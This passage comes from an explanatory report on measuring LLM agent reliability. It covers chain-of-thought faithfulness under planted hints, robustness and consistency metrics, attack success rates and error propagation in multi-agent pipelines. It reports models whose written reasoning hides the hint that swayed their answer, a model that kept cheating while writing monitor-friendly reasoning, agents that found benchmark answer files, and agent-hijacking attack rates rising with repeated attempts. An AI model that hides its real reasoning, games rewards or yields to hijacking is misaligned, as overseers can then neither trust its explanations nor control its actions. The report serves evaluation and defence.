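| Data attached to the question contains it (metadata) | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| The marking scheme reveals it (grader) | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| The model got it improperly (unethical) | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

The sycophancy result is worth recomputing. Both methods labelled 1,095 cases faithful and 54 unfaithful, so they agreed on 1,149 of 2,034, or 56.5%. Chance agreement and kappa are then:

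*pₑ = 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461 ≈ 0.537*

*κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06*

The kappa of 0.06 is low because Sonnet was much stricter than the combined method, not because the two methods are unrelated. The combined method labelled 1,978 cases faithful and Sonnet labelled 1,097. With those totals, they could have agreed on at most 1,153 cases, four more than they did, and kappa could not have exceeded about 0.064. The combined method also labelled faithful nearly every case that Sonnet did.

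In a typical disputed case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and says that it also arrives at B. The word search finds the mention of the professor and counts the case as faithful. Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because the model presents the hint as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible. Sonnet's is probably better for an auditor, because in every case in the study the model switched its answer to the hinted option, so its claim to have reached that answer independently is likely to be false.

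For the grader hints, the two methods disagreed on 543 individual cases, about one in five, but the disagreements mostly cancelled out, so the overall rates differ by only 2.9 points. Young concludes that the choice of classifier hardly matters there, which is true only of the average. The metadata hints also produced many disagreements in both directions, which can't be explained by one method being stricter than the other. In one example, a model writes that an answer fits "the expected format", and Sonnet takes this vague phrase as a reference to the hint.

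No human labelled any of the cases, so the study can't show which classifier is most accurate. The word search figures are also inconsistent. The rates by type of hint average about 82%, while the rates by model average 74.4%, even though both cover the same cases. The totals in the comparison between the combined method and Sonnet do add up. Young recommends using at least two classifiers and reporting the range. This is cheap, since Sonnet labelled all 10,276 cases for $48.99.

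### Unfaithful or just incomplete?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (ACL 2026), Zaman and Srivastava question the hint test. A model computes its answer through a huge number of operations at once, and a few paragraphs of text can't mention them all. An explanation that leaves out the hint may therefore be incomplete without being unfaithful.

The study first reproduced the usual result. Across three small models, three question sets and three types of hint, roughly 80% or more of the reasoning texts left out the hint that had changed the answer. The study then applied two other tests to the texts that had left out the hint.

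The first test replaces the whole reasoning text with three dots. If the model's answer changes, the reasoning mattered and is counted as faithful. Results varied widely. With Llama-3.2-3B and one type of hint, 58 of 95 texts passed, while with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B and another type, 1 of 471 did. The second test adjusts the model's weights to make it "unlearn" one step of the reasoning, then checks whether its answer changes. At least half of the Llama-3.2-3B texts that could be tested passed, but a text needed only one influential step to pass.

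They also drew 128 reasoning texts for each question and calculated the probability that at least one of *k* texts mentions the hint. For the professor hint, this probability reached about 90% for one model at *k* = 16. For the two subtler hints, it barely rose for the small models as *k* increased. The abstract attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but the experiment drew more texts without asking for longer ones.

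The rise is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure can't fall as *k* grows. If a model randomly mentions the hint in one text out of ten, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentions it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. If it mentions the hint in one text out of a thousand, the curve stays almost flat. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the steady rise and the difference between hints are evidence against chance, but different rates of mentioning each hint would explain both. The purchasing officer also reads only one explanation, so they may not see a mention that appears somewhere in 16 texts.

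Their strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a hint into two parts. Let *x* be the question and *c* the reasoning the model writes for it. Let *x*ₕ be the question with the hint, and *c*ₕ the reasoning it writes then, which doesn't mention the hint. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then for each question

*direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)*

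*indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)*

and the published figures average these over many questions. The direct effect comes from adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning. The indirect effect comes from removing the hint but keeping the reasoning that it produced.

In the supplier check, the hint would be "our trusted supplier". Suppose the probability of approval is 0.30 without the phrase. If the engineers add the phrase but keep the old reasoning, the probability rises to 0.45, so the direct effect is 0.15. If they remove the phrase but paste in the reasoning that the writer produced when it was present, the probability is 0.70, so the indirect effect is 0.40. Most of the phrase's influence therefore comes through reasoning that never mentions it.

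Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect for the professor hint with all three small models on all three sets of questions. The relative size of the direct and indirect effects varied. When data attached to the question revealed the answer, the direct effect was usually larger, as one would expect if the model chose its answer first and wrote reasoning to fit it. When the hint was a pattern of black squares beside the correct options, the indirect effect was generally larger. Llama-3.3-70B showed an indirect effect of the professor hint on both sets of questions used to test it. Qwen-3-32B had a negative indirect effect for the attached data, meaning that its reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

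So the written reasoning does help produce the answer, at least in these models, and the examples give some idea of how. In one, the model stretches "electrical path" to mean a physical path that must be clear, which allows it to reach the hinted answer. That argument helped produce the answer, but the hint led the model to stretch the term, and a reader of the text wouldn't find that out.

The study used a small open model to detect mentions of the hint, and this model was a fairly poor judge. It agreed with human labels on 80 of 100 texts, but always answering "no mention" would have been right on about 84, since only about 16 texts mentioned the hint. The judge's errors are less of a problem because about seven in eight of its "no mention" labels were correct. Zaman and Srivastava also repeated the first two tests on texts that contained no hint words and found the same overall pattern.

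### Disputes about the definition and disputes about the data

The two papers disagree mainly about the definition of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to include every causally important factor. They don't ask for every internal computation, but a hint that flips the answer is causally important, so by their definition an explanation that omits it is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava define faithfulness as a match between the explanation and the model's reasoning, and treat completeness as a separate property. Both papers accept that hints change answers and that the written reasoning often omits them, so no experiment could settle the disagreement. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful, and Barez and colleagues still recommend using it for communication and monitoring.

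*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires reasoning to be sufficient for the answer, necessary for it, and complete, and notes that a text can have any one of these properties without the others. Reporting a separate result for each property would be more informative than arguing over which one to call "faithfulness". Much of Young's sycophancy gap is also a matter of definition, because it depends on whether a mention is enough to count as faithful.

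More data would help resolve other disagreements, such as how often models use their written reasoning to reach an answer. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), Kudo, Aoki and colleagues found that models doing multi-step arithmetic had not worked out the answer before they started writing, but computed it as they wrote. This is good evidence of faithful reasoning, but on a task that models can hardly do without written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites other work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer, and both findings can be true for different tasks.

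Researchers also disagree about whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully, and about what Lanham and colleagues found. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that larger models were more faithful in that study, while Barez and colleagues and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cite it as evidence that they were less faithful. A stronger model may score worse because it can answer more questions without its reasoning, so damaging the reasoning changes fewer answers.

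Training models to score well would be risky, whichever definition is used. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write such reasoning but kept cheating. Zaman and Srivastava similarly worry that developers will train models to mention planted hints and learn nothing about the causes that matter in real use.

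The purchasing officer cares less about whether explanations are complete in general than about one factor, whether calling a company "our trusted supplier" makes approval more likely. The engineers can test this without reading any reasoning, by running each of 200 old requests several times with the phrase and several times without it. If approvals rise from 60% without the phrase to 75% with it, the phrase affects decisions, even if every report gives the laboratory test as the reason.

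## Measuring robustness under changed conditions

The engineers ran old requests with and without the phrase "our trusted supplier" to find out whether it sways the verdict. Researchers measure robustness with the same kind of experiment. They run the pipeline on a set of tasks, make a deliberate change that shouldn't affect its performance (a perturbation), run it again and compare the results.

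### What changes and what should stay the same

| What changes | Example in the supplier check | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The officer types "BX-40 fire cert ok??" instead of a full sentence | The verdict |
| Data format | A page gives the expiry date as 03/2028 instead of March 2028 | The verdict |
| Tool faults | The web search times out | The verdict, if a second search would find the certificate |
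| Unfamiliar tasks | The officer asks about a kind of battery the engineers never tested | The share of correct verdicts |
| Hostile input | A supplier writes its web page to mislead the software | The verdict, and the limits on what the agents may do |

An unfamiliar task has no original version to compare it with, so engineers can only compare success rates on old and new tasks, and the new ones may be harder. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates for leading models of about 77% on SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks, and 36% on a version with continually updated tasks. The gap may come partly from models having seen the older tasks in training and partly from differences in difficulty.

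Tool faults can also change the correct answer. If the search engine stays down, the supplier check should report that the evidence is inconclusive. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a system behaves reliably when it detects that its evidence is incomplete and hands the case to a person. A benchmark that accepts only the original answer would count this as a failure and make a cautious pipeline look less robust than one that guesses.

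For image classifiers, researchers can sometimes do better than testing a sample of changes. CLEVER, a 2018 score, estimates the smallest change to an image's pixels that would change its label, and related methods prove that no change below a certain size can do so. These methods need a sensible measure of a change's size, which free text lacks, since adding "not" can change the meaning more than rewording the whole text. They also typically need a fixed list of labels and access to the model's internals. Robustness scores for language-model pipelines are therefore mostly averages over the changes that were tested, and they don't guarantee how a pipeline will handle other changes.

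### The ratio and the consistency score

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, offer the most complete set of measures so far. By "reliability" the Princeton team means how dependably an agent behaves, which is different from the measurement reliability of a score. They divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, with twelve metrics in all. The three robustness metrics cover rewording, tool faults and changes in the environment, such as new data formats. All three use the same formula:

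*robustness = min(accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, 1)*

If an agent's accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when someone rewords the tasks, it scores 0.90 (72/80). The score is capped at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better after the change.

Consistency concerns what happens when nothing changes. For each task, let *p* be the share of repeated runs that succeed. Then

*outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks*

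A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed.

Two agents can both have an accuracy of 80% but differ in outcome consistency. Suppose one agent succeeds in four of five runs on every task. Each task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, so the agent's outcome consistency is also 0.36. The other agent solves the same 80% of tasks in every run and never solves the rest. Every task scores 1, so its outcome consistency is 1.

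Like the loan officer in the earlier example, the manufacturer is better off with errors it can predict, so it would usually prefer the second agent. But the first agent has an advantage that the score doesn't reflect. If its errors are independent, the majority verdict from five runs would be right about 94% of the time, whereas rerunning the second agent would not make it more accurate.

An early draft of the paper used a formula that scored a task zero if any of its runs disagreed. Under that formula, the first agent would have scored 0 instead of 0.36. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the team's results, four readers spotted the mistake. The old formula still appears, for example, in *Defining AI Agents*, a compendium from September 2026, so anyone comparing outcome-consistency scores needs to know which version produced them.

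They should also check the number of runs. With five runs per task, an agent with a true success rate of 80% on each task will succeed in all five runs on some tasks by chance, which raises its expected score from 0.36 to 0.49. An agent with a true success rate of 50% on each task would average 0.20, although its true score is zero.

### Steady paths and honest confidence

Two runs can reach the same verdict through different actions. Trajectory consistency compares those actions, first by how often each type occurs and then by their order. For example, the researcher agent might search, open a page, search again and open another page in one run, then do both searches before opening either page in the next. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits in a list of four actions, so the order scores 0.5. According to Princeton's *Methodology*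 page, the software compares only successful runs, because failed ones may differ for unrelated reasons.

A system is easier to audit when it takes consistent steps across runs, but these scores record only the type of each action. Raj and colleagues found runs that called the same tool with slightly different settings, and these scores treat such calls as identical. In the supplier check, searches for the BX-40 and the BX-45 would both count as "web search".

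An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that when it reports 80% confidence, it succeeds about 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, then grouped the tasks by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

Good calibration won't necessarily help the purchasing officer decide which reports to check. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always gives 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for good and bad reports. The team therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

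A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of new papers, objected that a model's self-reported confidence is often unreliable and depends on the wording of the question. Rabanser and colleagues respond that users of closed models usually have nothing better. That is a good reason to measure it, though different wording might produce a different score.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

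The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks:

- GAIA has 165 questions that call for web browsing, files or calculation. Software compares the agent's short answer with the correct one and requires a near-exact match.
- τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change or cancel bookings. Software checks whether the airline's database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

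Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. For the fault test, software interfered with 20% of tool calls, mostly by simulating timeouts, server errors and rate limits. For the environment test, the software renamed data fields and changed the format of dates, times and numbers.

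The tracker publishes scores for all 15 agents:

| Measure | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 52.8% | 80.0% |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to environment changes | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Trajectory consistency, mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
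| Trajectory consistency, order of actions | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Tool faults did little harm. Eight of the 15 agents scored 1.00, and only three scored below 0.95. Rewording separated the models more and affected all of them, with larger drops on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because an airline agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions, which limits the damage from a slight misreading, while on GAIA the same mistake can lead to a completely different search.

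Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run, but not in the same order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA has not. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, scores only 0.54 on discrimination. It scores 0.81 on a combined measure, the Brier score, which the team calculates as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (counting success as 1 and failure as 0). The agent would have scored 0.84 if it had reported 80% confidence every time.

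The team's main conclusion is that reliability has risen much less than accuracy. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. From the least to the most accurate agent, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall score rises only from 0.69 to 0.85. Newer models made small gains in reliability on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

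This comparison between two different scales needs some care, because an agent that starts at 0.69 can't gain 63 points, however good it becomes. In an essay on the earlier draft of *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slower progress is not necessarily slow. If the trend at the time continued in a straight line, agents would become fully reliable in three years. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

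On 25 November 2026, the newest models on the tracker were still GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from April or May, so its results may not hold for later models. While auditing their software, the team discovered that agents could find GAIA's correct answers in a stored file or on websites that host copies of the benchmark, which would have inflated accuracy. The final version blocks these routes.

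### Whether the changes were a fair test

The high scores for tool faults partly reflect an easy test. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. The probability that all three retries fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. The software injects faults into 20% of calls, so only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.105) leave the agent with a fault to handle. An agent that makes ten tool calls per task would face such a fault in about one task in five.

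The environment changes were mild too, and harsher ones can do far more damage. Raj and colleagues tested two agents, one running on GPT-5-mini and the other on Kimi-K2. When they reworded the instructions, agreement between runs on whether a task passed or failed stayed fairly high, at 0.75 to 0.90. But when they required function calls in XML instead of JSON, the more usual format, the Kimi agent's accuracy fell to 0.1%. It could make the same calls correctly in JSON, but its XML had missing brackets and mismatched tags.

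"Format" probably covers changes of very different sizes, which would explain why this seems to contradict the Princeton result that format matters less than wording. Renaming a field leaves the agent's job nearly the same, while asking for XML requires a skill that the model may lack. A vendor's claim that its agent is robust to format changes means little without a list of the changes tested.

Some of the measured harm from rewording may not be real. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared seven models across 12 prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity came from rigid answer matching. When an LLM judge graded the answers instead, scores varied much less between templates. GAIA requires a near-exact match, so an agent that answers a casually worded question with "about 2 million" could fail where the full figure would have passed. This might help explain why rewording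 did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench, which checks a database rather than the wording of an answer.

The new wording can also change the difficulty of a task. One example in the paper is a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city the question is about. GPT-4o wrote the versions, and the only automatic filter the paper describes removed leftover formatting and texts shorter than ten characters. People who build such a test for their own pipeline should read at least a sample of the reworded tasks.

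### How large a drop means something

Random variation between runs can be large. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports a task on which the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a set of 500 programming tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature zero. With the same variation per task, the score on a set of 26 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 6.6 points.

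The two agents from the earlier example show why consistency matters for interpreting a robustness score. Take the agent with an 80% chance of success on every task, and run it five times on 26 tasks, once with the original wording and once with new wording. Each accuracy figure rests on 130 runs, so its standard error is

*√(0.8 × 0.2 / 130) ≈ 0.035*

or 3.5 points, and the standard error of the difference between the two figures is about 5 points. A drop from 80% to 72%, which gives a robustness score of 0.90, is only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance. On GAIA's 165 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, and the same drop would be clear evidence of harm.

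The agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks has no such variation. If it fails even one of those tasks after a change in wording, the wording is the likely cause. But its accuracy on other airline tasks is still uncertain. If the 26 tasks are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval extends about 15 points either way.

Capping the ratio at 1 biases the score slightly downward. For the less consistent agent on 26 tasks, a change with no effect would push the ratio above 1 about half the time. The cap lowers those results to 1 but leaves results below 1 unchanged, so the average score would be about 0.975. Even a perfectly robust agent should therefore be expected to score slightly below 1 on average.

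Comparing the same tasks before and after the change makes better use of the data. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which counts the tasks that an agent solved in every run before the change but not after, and the tasks for which the reverse is true. With 26 tasks, six would have to get worse and none improve for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If four got worse and one improved, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

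Another approach compares the effect of a change with the effect of simply running the system again. *ReJump* (2025) divides the spread of a score across different wordings by its spread across repeated runs with the same wording. A ratio close to 1 means that rewording matters no more than rerunning. Raj and colleagues apply the idea to whole sequences of actions. If *S* is the average similarity between two runs, they calculate

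*difference = S(original, original) + S(changed, changed) − 2 × S(original, changed)*

Suppose pairs of original runs have an average similarity of 0.80, and so do pairs of changed runs. If the average similarity between original and changed runs is also 0.80, the difference is zero, and the change had no visible effect on the agent's behaviour. If it is only 0.65, the difference is 0.30.

For the supplier check, the engineers should first run a few dozen old requests several times each without changing anything. They need the results to estimate how many runs a test of reworded requests would take.

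### High scores for weak agents

An agent can be both robust and consistent by failing all the time. In the *SaaS-Bench* task, one model scored 0.10 in all three runs. The least accurate agent on the Princeton tracker is right only 16.7% of the time, but it scores 1.00 for robustness to tool faults and 0.80 for outcome consistency. The few tasks it can solve may be short ones with few tool calls, which would give the faults little chance to do harm. (For an agent that never succeeds, the robustness ratio is zero divided by zero.)

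Rabanser and colleagues ask people to report these scores alongside accuracy. Outcome consistency is only partly independent of accuracy, although they describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent with an accuracy of *a* can't score below (2*a* − 1)², so the minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.96 at 99%. The lowest outcome consistency on the tracker, 0.55, belongs to an agent with 50.3% accuracy, which is close to where the minimum is lowest. An agent that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy may therefore become more consistent without any work aimed at consistency.

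A stronger form of this objection is that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway and need no separate tests. The team accepts this for perfect agents but points out that current ones are far from perfect, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They estimate in their essay that an agent doing unsupervised, high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is reasonable for fire-safety certificates.

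Critics might also object that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless. The team responds that users can leave out measures that don't suit their purpose. They also admit their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they settled on the list before running the experiments, which makes it less likely that they picked metrics to fit their conclusion. They tried only one agent design per benchmark, so another design around the same model might score quite differently.

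Even an accurate robustness score doesn't predict how often a system will fail in use. Pan and colleagues compare perturbation tests to accelerated testing in engineering, where a laboratory might expose a part to far more heat or vibration than it normally meets. Engineers need to know how often those conditions occur to turn the result into a failure rate. Officers will word almost every request differently, but the search tool might fail once in a thousand calls, so a score of 0.90 for rewording should worry the manufacturer more than a 0.90 for tool faults. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends many of these measures for banks and similar firms, which would set minimum results before testing begins.

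### Attack success rate

Rabanser and colleagues left out deliberate attacks, which need a different kind of measure. Averaging over a sample of changes makes sense for accidental ones because they occur with some natural frequency, whereas an attacker looks for the one change that works.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a system to do something it shouldn't. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading. Researchers usually count the share of goals that attackers achieve, and they may allow several tries for each goal. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, then

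*chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ*

An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. In one published comparison, one attack method had 392 tries per goal and a success rate of 89%, while the other had one scored try per goal and a success rate of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that these figures can't show which method is better. Testers also can't use success rates to compare the safety of two systems unless they put the same effort into attacking both.

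In real systems, too, the success of attacks depends on the attacker's effort. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency, on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Across five harmful tasks, the average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts. In a separate test, existing attacks alone would have made the agent seem fairly safe, since the strongest worked 11% of the time. The strongest attack that the testers developed for this particular model worked 81% of the time.

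An average can also hide large differences between tasks. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success on every task, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The success rate after 25 attempts was only 80%, so the agent must have resisted some tasks nearly every time. CAISI's testers recommend reporting each task separately, partly because sending a harmless email to a stranger does much less damage than leaking a company's files.

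The same model can be safe in one setting and vulnerable in another. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports Anthropic's finding that none of 200 attempted attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

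An LLM judge often decides whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems against which attacks actually succeed half the time. A judge that is right in about 80% of cases for each system could still report success rates of 60% and 46%, because it counts more failed attacks as successes for the first system and misses more successful attacks for the second.

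A supplier who wants to deceive the manufacturer's pipeline can edit its own web page as often as it likes, at almost no cost, and needs only one approval. The engineers should therefore test with many attempts per goal and report how many they made. If they use a published rate based on a single attempt, they will probably underestimate the risk.

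## How errors pass from one agent to the next

A later agent can catch a mistake that came from a misleading web page, or garble information that came from a correct one. Engineers who test the four agents of the supplier check one at a time therefore can't combine the four scores into a score for the whole pipeline.

### What multiplication leaves out

Suppose the planner, the researcher and the writer each get their part right 95% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and any one mistake makes the draft wrong. The share of correct drafts is then

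*0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857*

The checker can move this figure either way. Its repair rate, *r*, is the share of wrong results that it puts right, and its harm rate, *h*, is the share of right results that it spoils. If *a* is the accuracy before checking, then

*accuracy after checking = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r*

A checker that repairs half of the wrong drafts and spoils 4% of the right ones raises accuracy from 85.7% to 89.4%. If it spoils 10%, accuracy falls to 84.3%, and the manufacturer would do better without it. The checker breaks even here if it spoils about 8.3% of the right drafts. This threshold is much lower when the drafts are better, because there are fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil. If 99% of the drafts were right, even the checker that spoils 4% would lower accuracy to 95.5%.

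Scores for single agents also don't measure what is lost between agents. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports losses of up to 40.5 percentage points at the handoffs, with the model, the stages and their prompts held fixed. Changing one stage's instruction raised the loss from 4.5 to 36.5 points. In the supplier check, the researcher might correctly note that an accredited laboratory tested the pack, but leave out that the accreditation doesn't cover fire tests. The writer could then summarise the notes accurately and still reach the wrong verdict.

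### Shared models and shared sources

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the stages err independently. If they don't, three stages that are each right 95% of the time can produce correct drafts anywhere from 85% of the time, if their errors never coincide, to 95%, if they always do. Shared errors therefore improve the results of a chain in which every stage has to be right, but they make it harder for one agent to catch another's mistakes, because a checker that fails on the same cases will miss them.

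In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often agents fail the same tasks. In the main experiment, two copies of the same Mistral model worked one after the other on 6,000 retail and finance tasks, and ordinary software scored the results. The first copy failed 39.4% of the tasks and the second failed 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed 36.3%. Both copies failed 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

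Some of this overlap may come from the second agent receiving bad work from the first, but the pattern also appeared when the agents couldn't see each other's output. Replacing the second copy with a Google model reduced the overlap from 90% to 79%. Using a different model consistently helped, but choosing one from a different vendor didn't reliably help further.

Other evidence suggests that using models from different vendors doesn't make their errors much more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. Agreement was slightly higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Agreement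 Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten LLM judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. At that correlation, averaging ten scores removes about as much random error as averaging three or four independent ones.

Combining programs from several agents can reduce failures even when the programs don't fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 programs that coding agents had written from one specification. The programs often failed on the same inputs, and many of these shared failures occurred where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures in a million tests from 387 to 131.

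Voting among agents can't help much if they all read the same false document. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran each question twice, once with an inserted error and once without. They tested three Qwen models in six arrangements of agents, on questions that require facts from several documents. Averaged across the arrangements, an error in the agents' shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. An error in only one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points.

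The arrangement of the agents also affected robustness, which accuracy on clean inputs predicted poorly. With one of the models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% (a robustness ratio of 0.21) in a mesh, where all agents exchange messages, but only from 34% to 28% (0.82) in a feedback loop.

In the supplier check, the writer and the checker both work from the researcher's notes. When the researcher copied the BX-45 certificate and labelled it BX-40, the checker had almost no chance of correcting the error, whichever model it ran on. Letting the checker open the certificate page would help more than switching to another vendor's model.

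### Repair and harm in practice

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) follows answers through a pipeline of three agents. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the task after seeing the proposal, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks, PythonIO (programming), LogiQA (logic) and AGIEval (standardised exams).

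Barrak compared a simple pipeline, in which each model passes on its current answer, with one with defined roles and structured handoffs. With Claude in all three roles, structure raised accuracy on the programming questions from 61% to 98%. With GPT-4o in all three, it raised accuracy on the exam questions from 57% to 77%. On the logic questions, no combination of models gained more than 4 points, and a few did slightly worse.

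Most of the gain on the programming questions probably came from the new prompts rather than the structured handoffs, which Barrak credits. Claude answered only 54% of these questions correctly on its own, but 96% as the planner in the structured pipeline, before any handoff had taken place. The later agents contributed more on the exam questions, where GPT-4o was right about 60% of the time as planner and the all-GPT-4o pipeline reached 77%.

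On the programming questions, Gemini alone scored 99% and GPT-4o alone scored 69%, while a simple pipeline of two Gemini stages followed by GPT-4o scored 72%. If the answers that reached GPT-4o were about as good as Gemini's own, GPT-4o made more than a quarter of the correct ones wrong. With defined roles and structured handoffs, the same three models scored 98%.

For the structured pipelines, Barrak reports how often the executor and the critic changed an answer for better or worse:

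| Model | Executor repaired | Executor spoiled | Critic repaired | Critic spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

These percentages are shares of all cases, including those with nothing to repair, so they aren't repair and harm rates as the formula above defines them. They match whole numbers of cases only for AGIEval, although Barrak describes them as totals across all the experiments. Claude's 10.01%, for example, is 79 out of 789. Judging by the planners' error rates, about 160 of those 789 answers were wrong when Claude received them, so it repaired roughly half. Gemini's 1.27% is low partly because it received fewer wrong answers, about 74, of which it repaired ten.

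Barrak recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. That combination scored the same as Gemini alone on the exam questions (92.4%) and the programming questions (99.2%), and slightly worse on the logic questions. The structured pipelines also cost two to three times as much as a single model. These results don't justify adding two agents to Gemini, although multiple-choice tests may not show what a pipeline can do on longer work.

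To repair an error, an agent has to notice it and then replace it with something correct. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) scores these two steps separately. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) followed 240 runs with deliberately degraded evidence. In 71 of them, the pipeline detected the problem but didn't recover, and only 17 runs succeeded. Among the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), agents detected the fault in a third but never removed it. That sample contains only failures, so it would miss most successful repairs. Failures of detection and correction need different fixes. A checker that overlooks wrong dates needs better evidence, while one that flags them and then approves the report needs different instructions or the power to stop the run.

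### Scoring each stage on correct input

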